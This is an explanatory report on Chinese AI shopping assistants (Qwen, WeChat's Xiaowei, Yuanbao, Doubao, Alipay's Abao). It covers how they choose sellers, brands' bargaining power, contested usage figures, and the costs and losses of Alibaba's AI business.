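The assistant has much more choice of seller when a customer says "Order me a coffee" than when they say "Order me a KFC lunch". For the coffee, it could offer pickup from Luckin, delivery from a nearby café through Taobao Flash Sale, or a list, and it could ask how far the customer is willing to walk. A sensible choice would depend on price, distance, waiting time and what the customer usually drinks, and these can point to different shops.

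Alibaba has an interest in the answer because it owns Taobao Flash Sale. Its revenue from instant retail, the fast delivery of meals and groceries, rose 22% to 58.8 billion yuan in the September quarter, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. A delivered coffee adds to that business, whereas a Luckin pickup order does not. But Alibaba doesn't expect instant retail as a whole to make a profit until its 2029 financial year. If it has to subsidize the rider, it might lose money on a delivered coffee and prefer that the customer pick it up.

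Alibaba also has an incentive to sell advertising in Qwen. Its revenue from merchants' advertising and marketing services fell 5% in the same quarter, though it rose 1% after adjusting for a merchant support program. Morgan Stanley expects China's consumer AI market to be worth about 300 billion yuan by 2030, mainly from advertising and commissions, according to 申 in *首发｜升级个人AI助理，千问将推出Personal Agent「千问Go！」*. That forecast covers the whole industry and isn't evidence that Alibaba sells places in Qwen's answers.

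Paid placement is also awkward in an assistant. A search page can show an advertisement above nine ordinary results, and the user can scroll past it, but an assistant that orders one coffee has no room for an advertisement. 沈 (2026), in *千问全面开放第三方入驻，微信AI智能体箭在弦上，AI大模型竞争迎来下半场*, argues that when the AI completes a task from start to finish, traditional advertising is hard to insert without spoiling the experience. A commission on completed orders would fit better, but it would give Alibaba a reason to favor whichever shop paid the highest rate.

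Alibaba's June statement and the August launch reports don't include a commission rate, a rule for choosing between two coffee shops, or a policy on paid placement. A coffee chain deciding whether to join would want all three.

China's E-Commerce Law offers some protection. Article 40 requires platforms to offer several ways to sort search results, such as by price, sales or reputation, and to label paid rankings as advertisements. Article 37 requires a platform to clearly mark its own retail business. The law dates from 2018 and was designed for pages of results, so it has no provision on how an assistant should comply when it gives a single recommendation.

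#### Experiments with AI buyers

Even an assistant with no commercial bias may make odd choices. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had several AI models buy from it. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, reviews and labels to measure each factor's effect separately.

All the models favored products in the top row, but the column they favored varied by model. They tended to avoid products labeled as sponsored and prefer those the platform endorsed. An "Alibaba recommends" label might therefore help a coffee shop more than an advertisement would. When the researchers had an AI system make small changes to sellers' product descriptions, some products gained substantial market share. KFC may therefore write separate burger descriptions for people and models.

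*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which 100 AI customer agents could search among 300 AI business agents, exchange messages with them and pay them. The customer agents strongly tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

If Qwen behaved like this, it could choose Luckin over a better café because Luckin's servers responded faster. Alibaba could prevent that fairly easily by waiting for all replies and then sorting them with ordinary software. Both studies used 2025 models in artificial markets, and neither tested the Qwen App, so they show which biases to check for but not how large they are today.

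#### Who might benefit

Some writers think assistants will help small businesses. In *微信AI这一步，正在重排中国AI的入口战* (2026), 王零壹 expects merchants to compete less on search ranking and more on how easily an agent can use their services. 钛媒体's *小微灰度的第130天* (2026), an article labeled as AI-generated, claims that WeChat's assistant will treat a new mini program with clear instructions the same as an established one.

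That seems too optimistic. According to the same article, Tencent has not published its ranking rules, so nobody outside the company can tell whether age, sales or brand recognition counts. A well-known chain is also more likely to have a branch nearby because it has more of them. But a small café with no advertising budget could gain from an assistant that actually looks for the closest good coffee.

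### Tencent and ByteDance

Alibaba's main rivals face the same problem of choosing a seller, but they differ in how many other companies stand between the customer's request and the shop.

#### WeChat and its mini programs

Tencent's messaging app WeChat already contains millions of mini programs, including KFC's. On 8 June, five days after Alibaba's announcement, Tencent published a guide for connecting them to an AI assistant. Meituan, Trip.com, Tongcheng Travel and the taxi company Didi joined the first tests, according to China Economic Review's *WeChat to integrate AI agent for food delivery, ride hailing apps* (2026). 钛媒体 also lists JD.com and KFC.

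One of the two ways a company can connect is automatic mode, in which it lets Tencent read its mini program's code and the assistant operates the existing pages. This takes almost no work, but the company can't control how the assistant interprets those pages. An assistant that does everything in the chat may also skip pages where a small developer earns money from ads.

In development mode, the company divides its service into separate functions, such as finding a store, looking up a drink and placing an order, and writes instructions for how they fit together. Tencent then scores the service, which needs at least 80 points each for completing the task, ease of use and technical performance, and at least 60 for the range of situations it covers. Passing makes the service eligible but doesn't guarantee that the assistant will ever choose it. A mini program that connects in neither way is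 not eligible.

The assistant, called Xiaowei (小微), entered limited testing around 20 June. When 界面新闻 asked it for a drink from the tea chain Heytea in an early test, Xiaowei let the user choose between ordering through Heytea's own mini program and Meituan's. If the user chooses Meituan, Meituan deals with the customer instead of Heytea, so a brand isn't guaranteed a direct order even when the user asks for it by name.

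虎嗅网's *微信推出AI助手小微 或成为全球用户规模第二的AI助手* (2026) found that Xiaowei still sent users to a mini program to finish most tasks. The writer thought Tencent was trying to avoid turning its partners into suppliers that customers no longer see. Some partners might not mind, because a company that tops up phone credit gains little when people look at its page.

Tencent has moved more slowly than it planned. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* that Tencent was aiming for a full launch in the third quarter, but on 28 October 钛媒体 still described the main entrance as a limited test. In November, WeChat began accepting development-mode mini programs for review, according to DoNews' *微信11月推出十大功能更新，覆盖小程序、公众号、视频号及企微* (2026). Until then, apparently only companies working directly with Tencent could use that mode.

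#### Yuanbao and Meituan's agent

In June, 沈 reported an agreement to connect Yuanbao, Tencent's separate assistant app, to Xiaomei (小美), Meituan's AI agent. A user who wanted lunch would ask for it in Yuanbao, and Xiaomei would find the meal and order it through Meituan.

This gives Yuanbao access to a huge number of restaurants through one partner. It also puts two assistants between KFC and the customer. Yuanbao interprets the request, and Xiaomei chooses among the restaurants on Meituan. KFC could improve its Meituan listing, but this route would give it no direct connection to Yuanbao.

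#### Doubao

ByteDance owns Doubao and the short-video app Douyin, which has its own shopping business. It has also tried to reach other companies' services by operating their apps. In December 2025 it released a preview of a Doubao assistant on a phone made by ZTE's Nubia brand. The assistant could read the screen and tap buttons for the user. Some users then had trouble with their WeChat accounts, and ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat.

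王芳洁 wrote in *成为AI入口之后* (July 2026) that most Chinese assistants other than Alipay's and Qwen still went no further than shopping advice. The article favors Alipay, so its ranking of rivals may be biased. In late September, 华尔街见闻 reported in a headline that Doubao was preparing a personal assistant called Spell, which had been in internal testing since April.

| Assistant | Route to a shop | Progress by December 2026 |
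|---|---|---|
| Qwen App | A skill or brand agent from the company, or one of Alibaba's own services | Skills since June; open platform since August |
| WeChat's Xiaowei | The company's mini program, or a delivery platform's | Limited test in late October; development mode open for review in November |
| Yuanbao | Meituan's agent, Xiaomei | Partnership reported in June |
| Doubao | ByteDance's own services; screen control on a test phone | Personal assistant reportedly planned in September |
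| Alipay's Abao | A tool, skill or agent from the company | Open platform in invitation-only testing since July |

### Alipay: connect once, distribute widely

KFC, Luckin and Mixue would have to repeat a lot of work to join each assistant separately. WeChat, for example, uses its own version of MCP, so a company can't reuse the instructions it wrote for another platform without changes. Alipay offers to do much of this work for them.

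On 7 July it opened an AI platform for invited companies, including all three chains. A company prepares its service as an MCP tool, a skill or an agent and connects it once to Alipay's assistant, Abao (阿宝). The company can then offer the same service through other assistants, including those in phones, cars and AI glasses. According to the company text carried by 财经网, Alipay handles the conversion between formats.

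The connection to phones and other devices uses a protocol called Agent Hub Access. Alipay's *Exploration and Practice of Agent Interconnection* (2026), a set of slides for a web standards meeting, divides the process into three stages. With an imaginary Luckin order, they would work like this:

1. **Find the services.** The phone's assistant looks up what Alipay can provide and adds coffee ordering to its list.
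2. **Clarify the request.** When the user asks for a coffee, the phone sends the request to an Alipay agent running in the background. The agent can ask about size or sugar, and it returns text and data for the phone to display.
3. **Complete the order.** Alipay comes to the front of the screen, and the user finishes there.

The last stage addresses a common worry among brands. Alipay says one of its goals is to keep the brand and the experience consistent on every device. If the final screen is Luckin's mini program inside Alipay, Luckin keeps its own pictures, prices and offers at the moment of purchase. The slides don't show an order from Luckin or any other restaurant, so this is only how the design could work.

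Alipay had already tried the protocol with the phone makers OPPO and Honor. It reported reaching more than 100 million devices and improving efficiency tenfold. But "reaching" a device doesn't mean its owner used the feature, and the slides don't show how Alipay measured efficiency. The examples are mostly everyday services such as public transport and bill payments. Alipay also worked with the carmaker BYD on parking and refueling, and with Xiaomi and Rokid on glasses. The slides show the names or logos of many other products, including Siri and Doubao, as examples of places where people might use AI, but don't present them as partners.

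王芳洁 argues that most merchants can't deploy AI alone and need a system like this. The article contrasts Alipay with OpenAI, which let people buy inside ChatGPT but had only 12 merchants fully working by March 2026. OpenAI then cut the feature back and relied more on connected apps from companies such as Target and Instacart. The comparison supports the view that payment, stock and refunds are harder to connect than a chat window, but it doesn't show that Alipay has solved these problems for thousands of small shops.

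A brand that uses Alipay to avoid depending on each assistant could end up depending on Alipay. According to the company text, Alipay's model matches customers' requests with services as well as converting formats. If a phone sends Alipay a request for "a coffee", Alipay may be the one that chooses between Luckin and Mixue.

### Assistants that work across apps

A skill works only if the company that owns the service builds or approves it. Phone makers and AI companies are also developing assistants that can use several existing apps to finish a task, much as a person would.

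This became easier in June, when WeChat agreed to accept commands from phone assistants. In *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent*, Chang (2026) names Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo among the phone makers preparing to support the feature, and describes the decision as a reversal of Tencent's earlier reluctance.

Alibaba's Qwen Intelligence includes models and ready-made agents for tasks that involve several apps. Zhang reported that Honor was the first phone maker to adopt it and planned to include it in its Magic9 phones, due on 28 September. An Honor owner could therefore order the same KFC meal through the phone's assistant, Alipay's protocol or WeChat. A different company would interpret the request in each case.

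Alibaba announced Qwen Go!, a personal assistant for consumers inside the Qwen App, on 13 October, according to 新浪网's *千问推出个人AI助理「千问Go！」* (2026). It runs on Alibaba's cloud computers, where it can open websites and apps, and it can also phone businesses. 陈 (2026) writes in *阿里千问将推出Personal Agent千问Go* that it works on authorized platforms, but doesn't say whether the user, the platform or both must authorize it.

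In one test, a user wanted compensation for a delayed flight but couldn't remember which flight it was. According to 申, Qwen Go! checked four orders with four airlines and identified a China Eastern flight. It couldn't reach the airline by phone, so it switched to a text chat. Customer service offered vouchers worth 70 yuan. The user didn't want them, and after several more messages Qwen Go! obtained 70 yuan in cash.

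China Eastern's skill in the Qwen App sells the airline's services, while Qwen Go! argued with customer service on a passenger's behalf. If many passengers used Qwen Go! this way, airlines would pay claims that people now abandon because they take too long. China Eastern might welcome ticket sales through Qwen and still want to limit what Qwen Go! can do.

In another test, the assistant searched a user's Taobao orders and recovered 52 yuan after a pan fell in price. 每日经济新闻's *千问Go！”即将发布，AI已能协商航班理赔、预约场馆* (2026) reports that users can watch the assistant work and stop it at any time, and that such assistants need permission from outside platforms to act. All these cases came from users with early access, who were more likely to share successes than failures, so they don't show how often Qwen Go! finishes a task.

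An assistant of this kind could bring KFC orders without a new skill, but KFC would have less control over it. The assistant might misread a menu designed for people or compare KFC's price with five competitors' before every purchase. KFC has a reason to cooperate on a skill, because accurate data from its own system should lead to fewer wrong orders.

### How joining several platforms affects bargaining power

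A brand can resist a high fee if its customers will follow it elsewhere. Suppose that 100 people a day order from Luckin through Qwen and that each order earns Luckin 5 yuan before any fee. If Luckin left Qwen and 70 of them ordered through its own app instead, it would lose 30 orders and the 150 yuan it earns from them. Luckin would therefore do better to stay on Qwen as long as the fee was below 1.50 yuan per order.

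Suppose that Luckin is also available in WeChat and Alipay, and that 90 of the 100 customers would follow it there. Leaving Qwen would cost Luckin only 50 yuan, so the highest acceptable fee falls to 50 fen. These numbers are invented, and the result holds only if the other channels charge nothing. If every assistant charged a similar fee, being on all of them would help Luckin much less.

Customers follow a brand only if they want that brand specifically. Someone who asks Qwen for a Luckin latte will notice if Luckin disappears, but someone who asks for "a coffee" may accept the next suggestion without knowing Luckin was ever an option. Luckin's bargaining power therefore depends partly on whether people keep asking for it by name, so it has a reason to keep advertising to people as well as making its service easy for AI to use.

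Alibaba also has less power to demand exclusivity than it once had. In 2021 China's market regulator fined it 18.2 billion yuan for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. An explicit rule requiring Luckin to leave WeChat before joining Qwen would risk a similar penalty. If Qwen instead recommended Luckin less often for staying on WeChat, that would be harder to detect.

Joining Alipay as well as Qwen makes a brand less independent than joining two unrelated platforms would, because Alipay's owner is an Alibaba affiliate. WeChat is a more useful alternative in a dispute with Alibaba, and KFC is testing its service there too. A single café has fewer choices. It could appear in WeChat with little work by letting Tencent read its mini program, but if Qwen or WeChat then raised fees or stopped recommending the café, few customers would be likely to ask for it by name.

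## How much the service is used and what it costs

The largest figures Alibaba has given for the Qwen App are for conversations and people who tried a feature, not completed orders. On 3 June 2026, a manager responsible for Qwen's products told the Southern Metropolis Daily that the app handled more than 100 million service conversations a day. In August, according to 饶, Alibaba's management said that 250 million people had tried AI shopping for the first time through the app since its launch.

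Estimates of the app's monthly users differ widely. The research firm QuestMobile estimated 167 million in a report released on 14 July, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile: China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026). Four months earlier, Alibaba had announced more than 300 million, according to Deep News' *Alibaba Reports Q3 FY2026 Revenue of 284.84 Billion Yuan*.

### The published figures

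| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 73.5 million | People who used Qwen that day | QuestMobile, in Michigan Public |
| Lunar New Year | More than 130 million | People who tried having an agent do a task | Unnamed data, in the Southern Metropolis Daily |
| 19 March | More than 300 million | Monthly active users | Alibaba's results, in Deep News |
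| 3 June | More than 100 million a day | Service conversations | A Qwen manager, in the Southern Metropolis Daily |
| 14 July | 167 million | Monthly active users | QuestMobile, in TechNode |
| August | 250 million | People who had tried AI shopping since launch | Alibaba's management, in 饶 |

The manager gave the figure of 100 million conversations a day while describing Alibaba's own connected services, two months before the first public brand agents appeared, so it provides almost no information about outside brands.

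The 130 million figure covers any task an agent carried out, which could include booking a taxi, while the 250 million figure covers only shopping. The difference of 120 million is therefore not the number of people who started shopping through Qwen between February and August.

### Trial users, conversations and orders

Suppose a customer opens the Qwen App on Monday and asks for a KFC meal for two. They ask for a different drink, then close the app without buying anything. On Tuesday they open it again, order the meal and pay. The customer would add to the various counts as follows, assuming that a "use" means opening the app:

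| Count | After Monday | After Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | 1 | 1 |
| People who have tried AI shopping | 1 | 1 |
| Uses | 1 | 2 |
| Service conversations, if each visit is one | 1 | 2 |
| Service conversations, if each message is one | 2 | 3 |
| Completed orders | 0 | 1 |

KFC earns money only from the last row. The trial count includes customers who don't buy the meal, unless Alibaba requires a purchase before it counts someone as having "experienced" AI shopping. 饶 doesn't give Alibaba's rule for counting trials.

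Alibaba's total of 250 million also can't fall when people stop using AI shopping, because it counts everyone who has tried the feature since the app's launch. QuestMobile's monthly count of 167 million users gives a rough idea of how many had stopped opening the app. Even if all 167 million had tried AI shopping, the other 83 million people in Alibaba's total, a third of it, were missing from the monthly count. This comparison is loose, because Alibaba gave its total later in the summer and may count accounts where QuestMobile counts devices.

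Completion and repeat rates would be much more informative. 饶 writes that the user experience, the share of tasks completed and the resulting sales still need to be verified. For KFC, the most useful figures would be how many people who asked for a meal paid for it, how many of those orders were correct, and how many customers ordered through Qwen again the next month. The totals in the first table can't be broken down that way or by brand.

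### What the subsidies did to the early counts

Alibaba's Lunar New Year campaign offered 3 billion yuan in incentives, or about 23 yuan for each of the 130 million people who tried an agent task, if all the money went to them. Michigan Public reported that the giveaways drove daily use of AI platforms to record highs and caused chaos in some takeaway shops as orders surged. QuestMobile counted 73.5 million Qwen users on 7 February, as the promotion was taking off.

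Real people placed these orders, and the campaign tested Alibaba's systems under heavy load. But someone who opens an app for a free drink may not want to pay for one there. Suppose 1,000 people try to order through Qwen in February, 700 complete a subsidized order, and 70 come back in March and pay the normal price. The campaign report could truthfully list 1,000 trial users, but a café owner deciding whether to join would care mostly about the 70 who returned.

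It's hard to say how much of the gap between Alibaba's 300 million monthly users and QuestMobile's later 167 million is a real decline. Alibaba may have included people who used Qwen on the web or a PC, and there is no QuestMobile monthly figure for February to compare with. Still, the gap suggests that many people left once the offers ended, as does Alipay's count of agent payments, which appears to have grown much more slowly after February.

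### Can 100 million conversations a day be right?

At 100 million service conversations a day, the app would handle 3 billion in a 30-day month. That would be about 18 per user by QuestMobile's count of 167 million users, or 10 by Alibaba's count of 300 million.

QuestMobile reportedly found that the average Qwen user used the app 17.4 times in June, for a total of 22.9 minutes. For 167 million users, that works out to about 97 million uses a day. This total covers every purpose, including homework, translation and idle questions, so it is too low to account for 100 million service conversations a day unless some uses include more than one.

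The most likely explanation is that one use can include several service conversations. If a third of the 97 million daily uses involved a service, and each of those included a little over three service conversations, the total would reach 100 million. This is plausible if Alibaba counts each message separately. For example, a customer could open the app once, then send one message to ask for a nearby KFC, another to change the drink and a third to ask how long the walk will take.

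The time people spend in the app supports this reading. By the same figures, Qwen users spend a total of about 127 million minutes a day in it. Even if they used it only for services, 100 million conversations would average 76 seconds each. A question about the weather takes less than that, but choosing a flight, a seat and a hotel usually takes more. Either most service conversations are very short, or Alibaba is counting something smaller than what most people would call a conversation.

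The two companies could also be measuring different things. QuestMobile's figures cover AI-native apps, which it counts separately from AI plugins and device makers' built-in assistants. If they cover only phones, they leave out people who use Qwen on a PC or in a browser. Alibaba may count any question about a route or a shop's opening hours as a service. Any of these differences would explain such a small gap, so the QuestMobile figures don't show that Alibaba's claim is false. But they make it very unlikely that the app was handling close to 100 million purchases a day.

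#### Qwen compared with other assistants

Qwen had 167 million monthly users, the second-largest audience among the AI-native apps that QuestMobile measured. TechNode gives 382 million for ByteDance's Doubao and 130 million for DeepSeek. The three figures add up to 679 million, but AI-native apps had only 499 million users altogether, so many people must use more than one.

Across AI-native apps, users averaged 92.7 uses and 183 minutes a month, more than five times the number of uses reported for Qwen and eight times the minutes. Doubao's huge audience probably has a large influence on these averages, though they include other apps too.

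If the group average is per person, Qwen reached about a third of all users of AI-native apps but accounted for about 6% of their uses and 4% of their time. Many people seem to have Qwen on their phones but do most of their chatting in other apps.

Infrequent use may not matter much for a shopping assistant. A person who spends a few minutes ordering lunch through Qwen twice a week may be worth more to Alibaba than someone who chats with Doubao for an hour every evening. But infrequent use gives Luckin fewer chances to reach a customer who buys coffee every day. It also makes the proactive messages that Alibaba described in June more valuable, since they could bring people back.

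### The loss in Alibaba's AI business

Alibaba's accounts combine the Qwen App with other businesses. Its June-quarter results introduced a segment called AI Labs and Applications, which consists of the laboratories that develop Alibaba's models, the Qwen consumer business, and QwenWork, its office product.

*外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (饶 and 王汉星, 2026) reports that this segment had revenue of 4.435 billion yuan in the September quarter, up 51% from a year earlier, and a loss of 10.503 billion yuan. The loss is measured as adjusted EBITA, which excludes interest, tax, amortization and certain other items, such as share-based pay.

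Adding the revenue to the loss gives costs of about 14.9 billion yuan, so the segment spent roughly 3.40 yuan for every yuan of revenue. A year earlier it lost 3.435 billion yuan on costs of about 6.4 billion, by the same calculation. Costs more than doubled while revenue grew by half.

Alibaba attributed the larger loss to its investment in AI capabilities and to higher inference costs for the Qwen App, which are the costs of running the model each time someone uses it. Neither account includes a breakdown of how much each contributed.

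The segment's loss includes the model laboratories as well as the app, though readers could take the ten-billion-yuan investment in "Qwen" in 饶's headline to be the app's loss. In September Alibaba released the model Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), according to 程 (2026) in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*. Developing a model that size is expensive, and Alibaba would probably have done it for its cloud customers even without the app.

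Dividing the entire loss by QuestMobile's figure of 167 million monthly users gives about 63 yuan per user for the quarter, or 21 yuan a month. The app's loss per user is probably well below that, because the laboratories must account for much of the total.

The segment lost less than in the June quarter, when it lost about 13.9 billion yuan. 王汉星 writes that Alibaba spent aggressively on the app at the start of the year and later concentrated on a small number of more valuable uses of AI, such as office work. Lower spending on promotion could explain part of the improvement, but the published figures don't separate promotion costs from computing costs.

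Alibaba can afford losses on this scale for some time. By the same measure, its e-commerce business made 38.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, almost four times what AI Labs and Applications lost. The cloud business made 8.8 billion yuan, not enough to cover the loss by itself.

Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan on capital investment in the quarter, up 60%, and had a free cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan. Part of the increase in investment went on processors suited to agents. Chief executive Eddie Wu said Alibaba might reduce its long-term plans for building computing capacity because computing policies were changing around the world. He said he expected cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028.

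If Alibaba has too few chips to meet demand from its cloud customers, every free conversation in the app uses computing capacity that it could have rented out. The accounts don't show that lost revenue as a cost of the app.

### Why an order costs more to run than a chat

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the computing cost rises with the number of tokens. A simple question may need only one run of the model, but a KFC order can need several because the model runs again after each call to KFC's system. Each time, it usually has to process the earlier conversation again, along with the system's latest response. A long menu in that response can add far more text than the customer typed.

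懒人's test of Luckin's command-line tool gives some idea of how much computing an order takes. Ordering one coffee used 70,000 tokens, according to the article's title. At an invented price of 10 yuan per million tokens, that would cost 0.70 yuan. A 5% commission on the 13.90 yuan coffee would just about cover this, leaving nothing for staff, promotion or model training.

Failed orders make this worse because they use tokens without bringing in a commission. If only six in ten attempts ended in a purchase, the computing cost per completed order would rise from 70 fen to about 1.17 yuan. 懒人 used a different model and a clumsy tool, so Qwen may need far fewer tokens. Alibaba could also cut the cost by sending simple orders to a smaller model, or by reusing a processed copy of KFC's menu for later customers.

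饶 points out that more users don't necessarily bring more profit, because heavier use and more complex tasks need more computing. An ordinary shopping app costs very little extra to run while a customer compares burgers for ten minutes, but an assistant has to run the model each time the customer asks about one. According to 程, the app now offers help in more than 20 service areas, including shopping, travel, work and study. Many of these involve long tasks, and few end in an obvious purchase.

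### Where the income could come from

Sales on Alibaba's own sites are the clearest source of income from the app. People have been able to buy from Taobao through Qwen since January, and Taobao's merchants pay Alibaba for advertising and other services. This income presumably appears in the e-commerce segment, while the cost of running the assistant is counted in AI Labs and Applications. If so, that segment's loss makes the app look worse financially than it is for Alibaba as a whole.

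The size of the benefit depends on how many of those purchases would not have happened without Qwen. If a customer uses Qwen to buy washing powder they would otherwise have bought in the Taobao app, the purchase adds a computing cost but no extra sale. Neither 饶 nor 程 gives a value for Taobao sales made through Qwen.

**Subscriptions** would bring in a steadier income, but many people would have to pay. If 1% of the 167 million users QuestMobile counted subscribed, Alibaba would have 1.67 million subscribers. The table shows how much they would pay in total each quarter at three possible prices.

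| Monthly price | Income per quarter from 1.67 million subscribers | Share of the segment's September-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 19 yuan | About 95 million yuan | 2% |
| 49 yuan | About 245 million yuan | 6% |
| 128 yuan | About 641 million yuan | 14% |

Even at the highest price, the total is only about 6% of the segment's loss. Paying users are also likely to use the assistant more, which would raise inference costs. Alibaba attributed the segment's revenue growth mainly to demand for AI agents, but that demand could have come largely from offices using QwenWork.

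Alibaba publishes a count of paying customers for Accio, its AI tool for international trade. 程 reports that 100,000 companies were paying for it in the September quarter, twice as many as in the previous quarter, but gives no equivalent figure for the Qwen App. Businesses may be easier to charge than consumers, though 饶 reports that some merchants said Alibaba's AI tools for online shops produced distorted pictures and saw little reason to keep paying for extra functions.

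Commission income from outside brands would depend on the number of orders. At a hypothetical fee of one yuan per order, Alibaba would need about 11 million outside orders a day to earn a billion yuan in a quarter. That is one order for every nine of the service conversations it reported in June, and most of those conversations probably involved its own services. A percentage fee would bring in more on a flight or a flat rental than on a coffee, which gives Alibaba a reason to want partners such as China Eastern and Ziroom as well as drinks chains.

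**Advertising**, unlike commissions, could earn money from conversations that don't lead to an order. Alibaba already sells a lot of advertising on Taobao, so it has the advertisers and the sales staff. Neither account of the September-quarter results mentions advertising revenue from the Qwen App.
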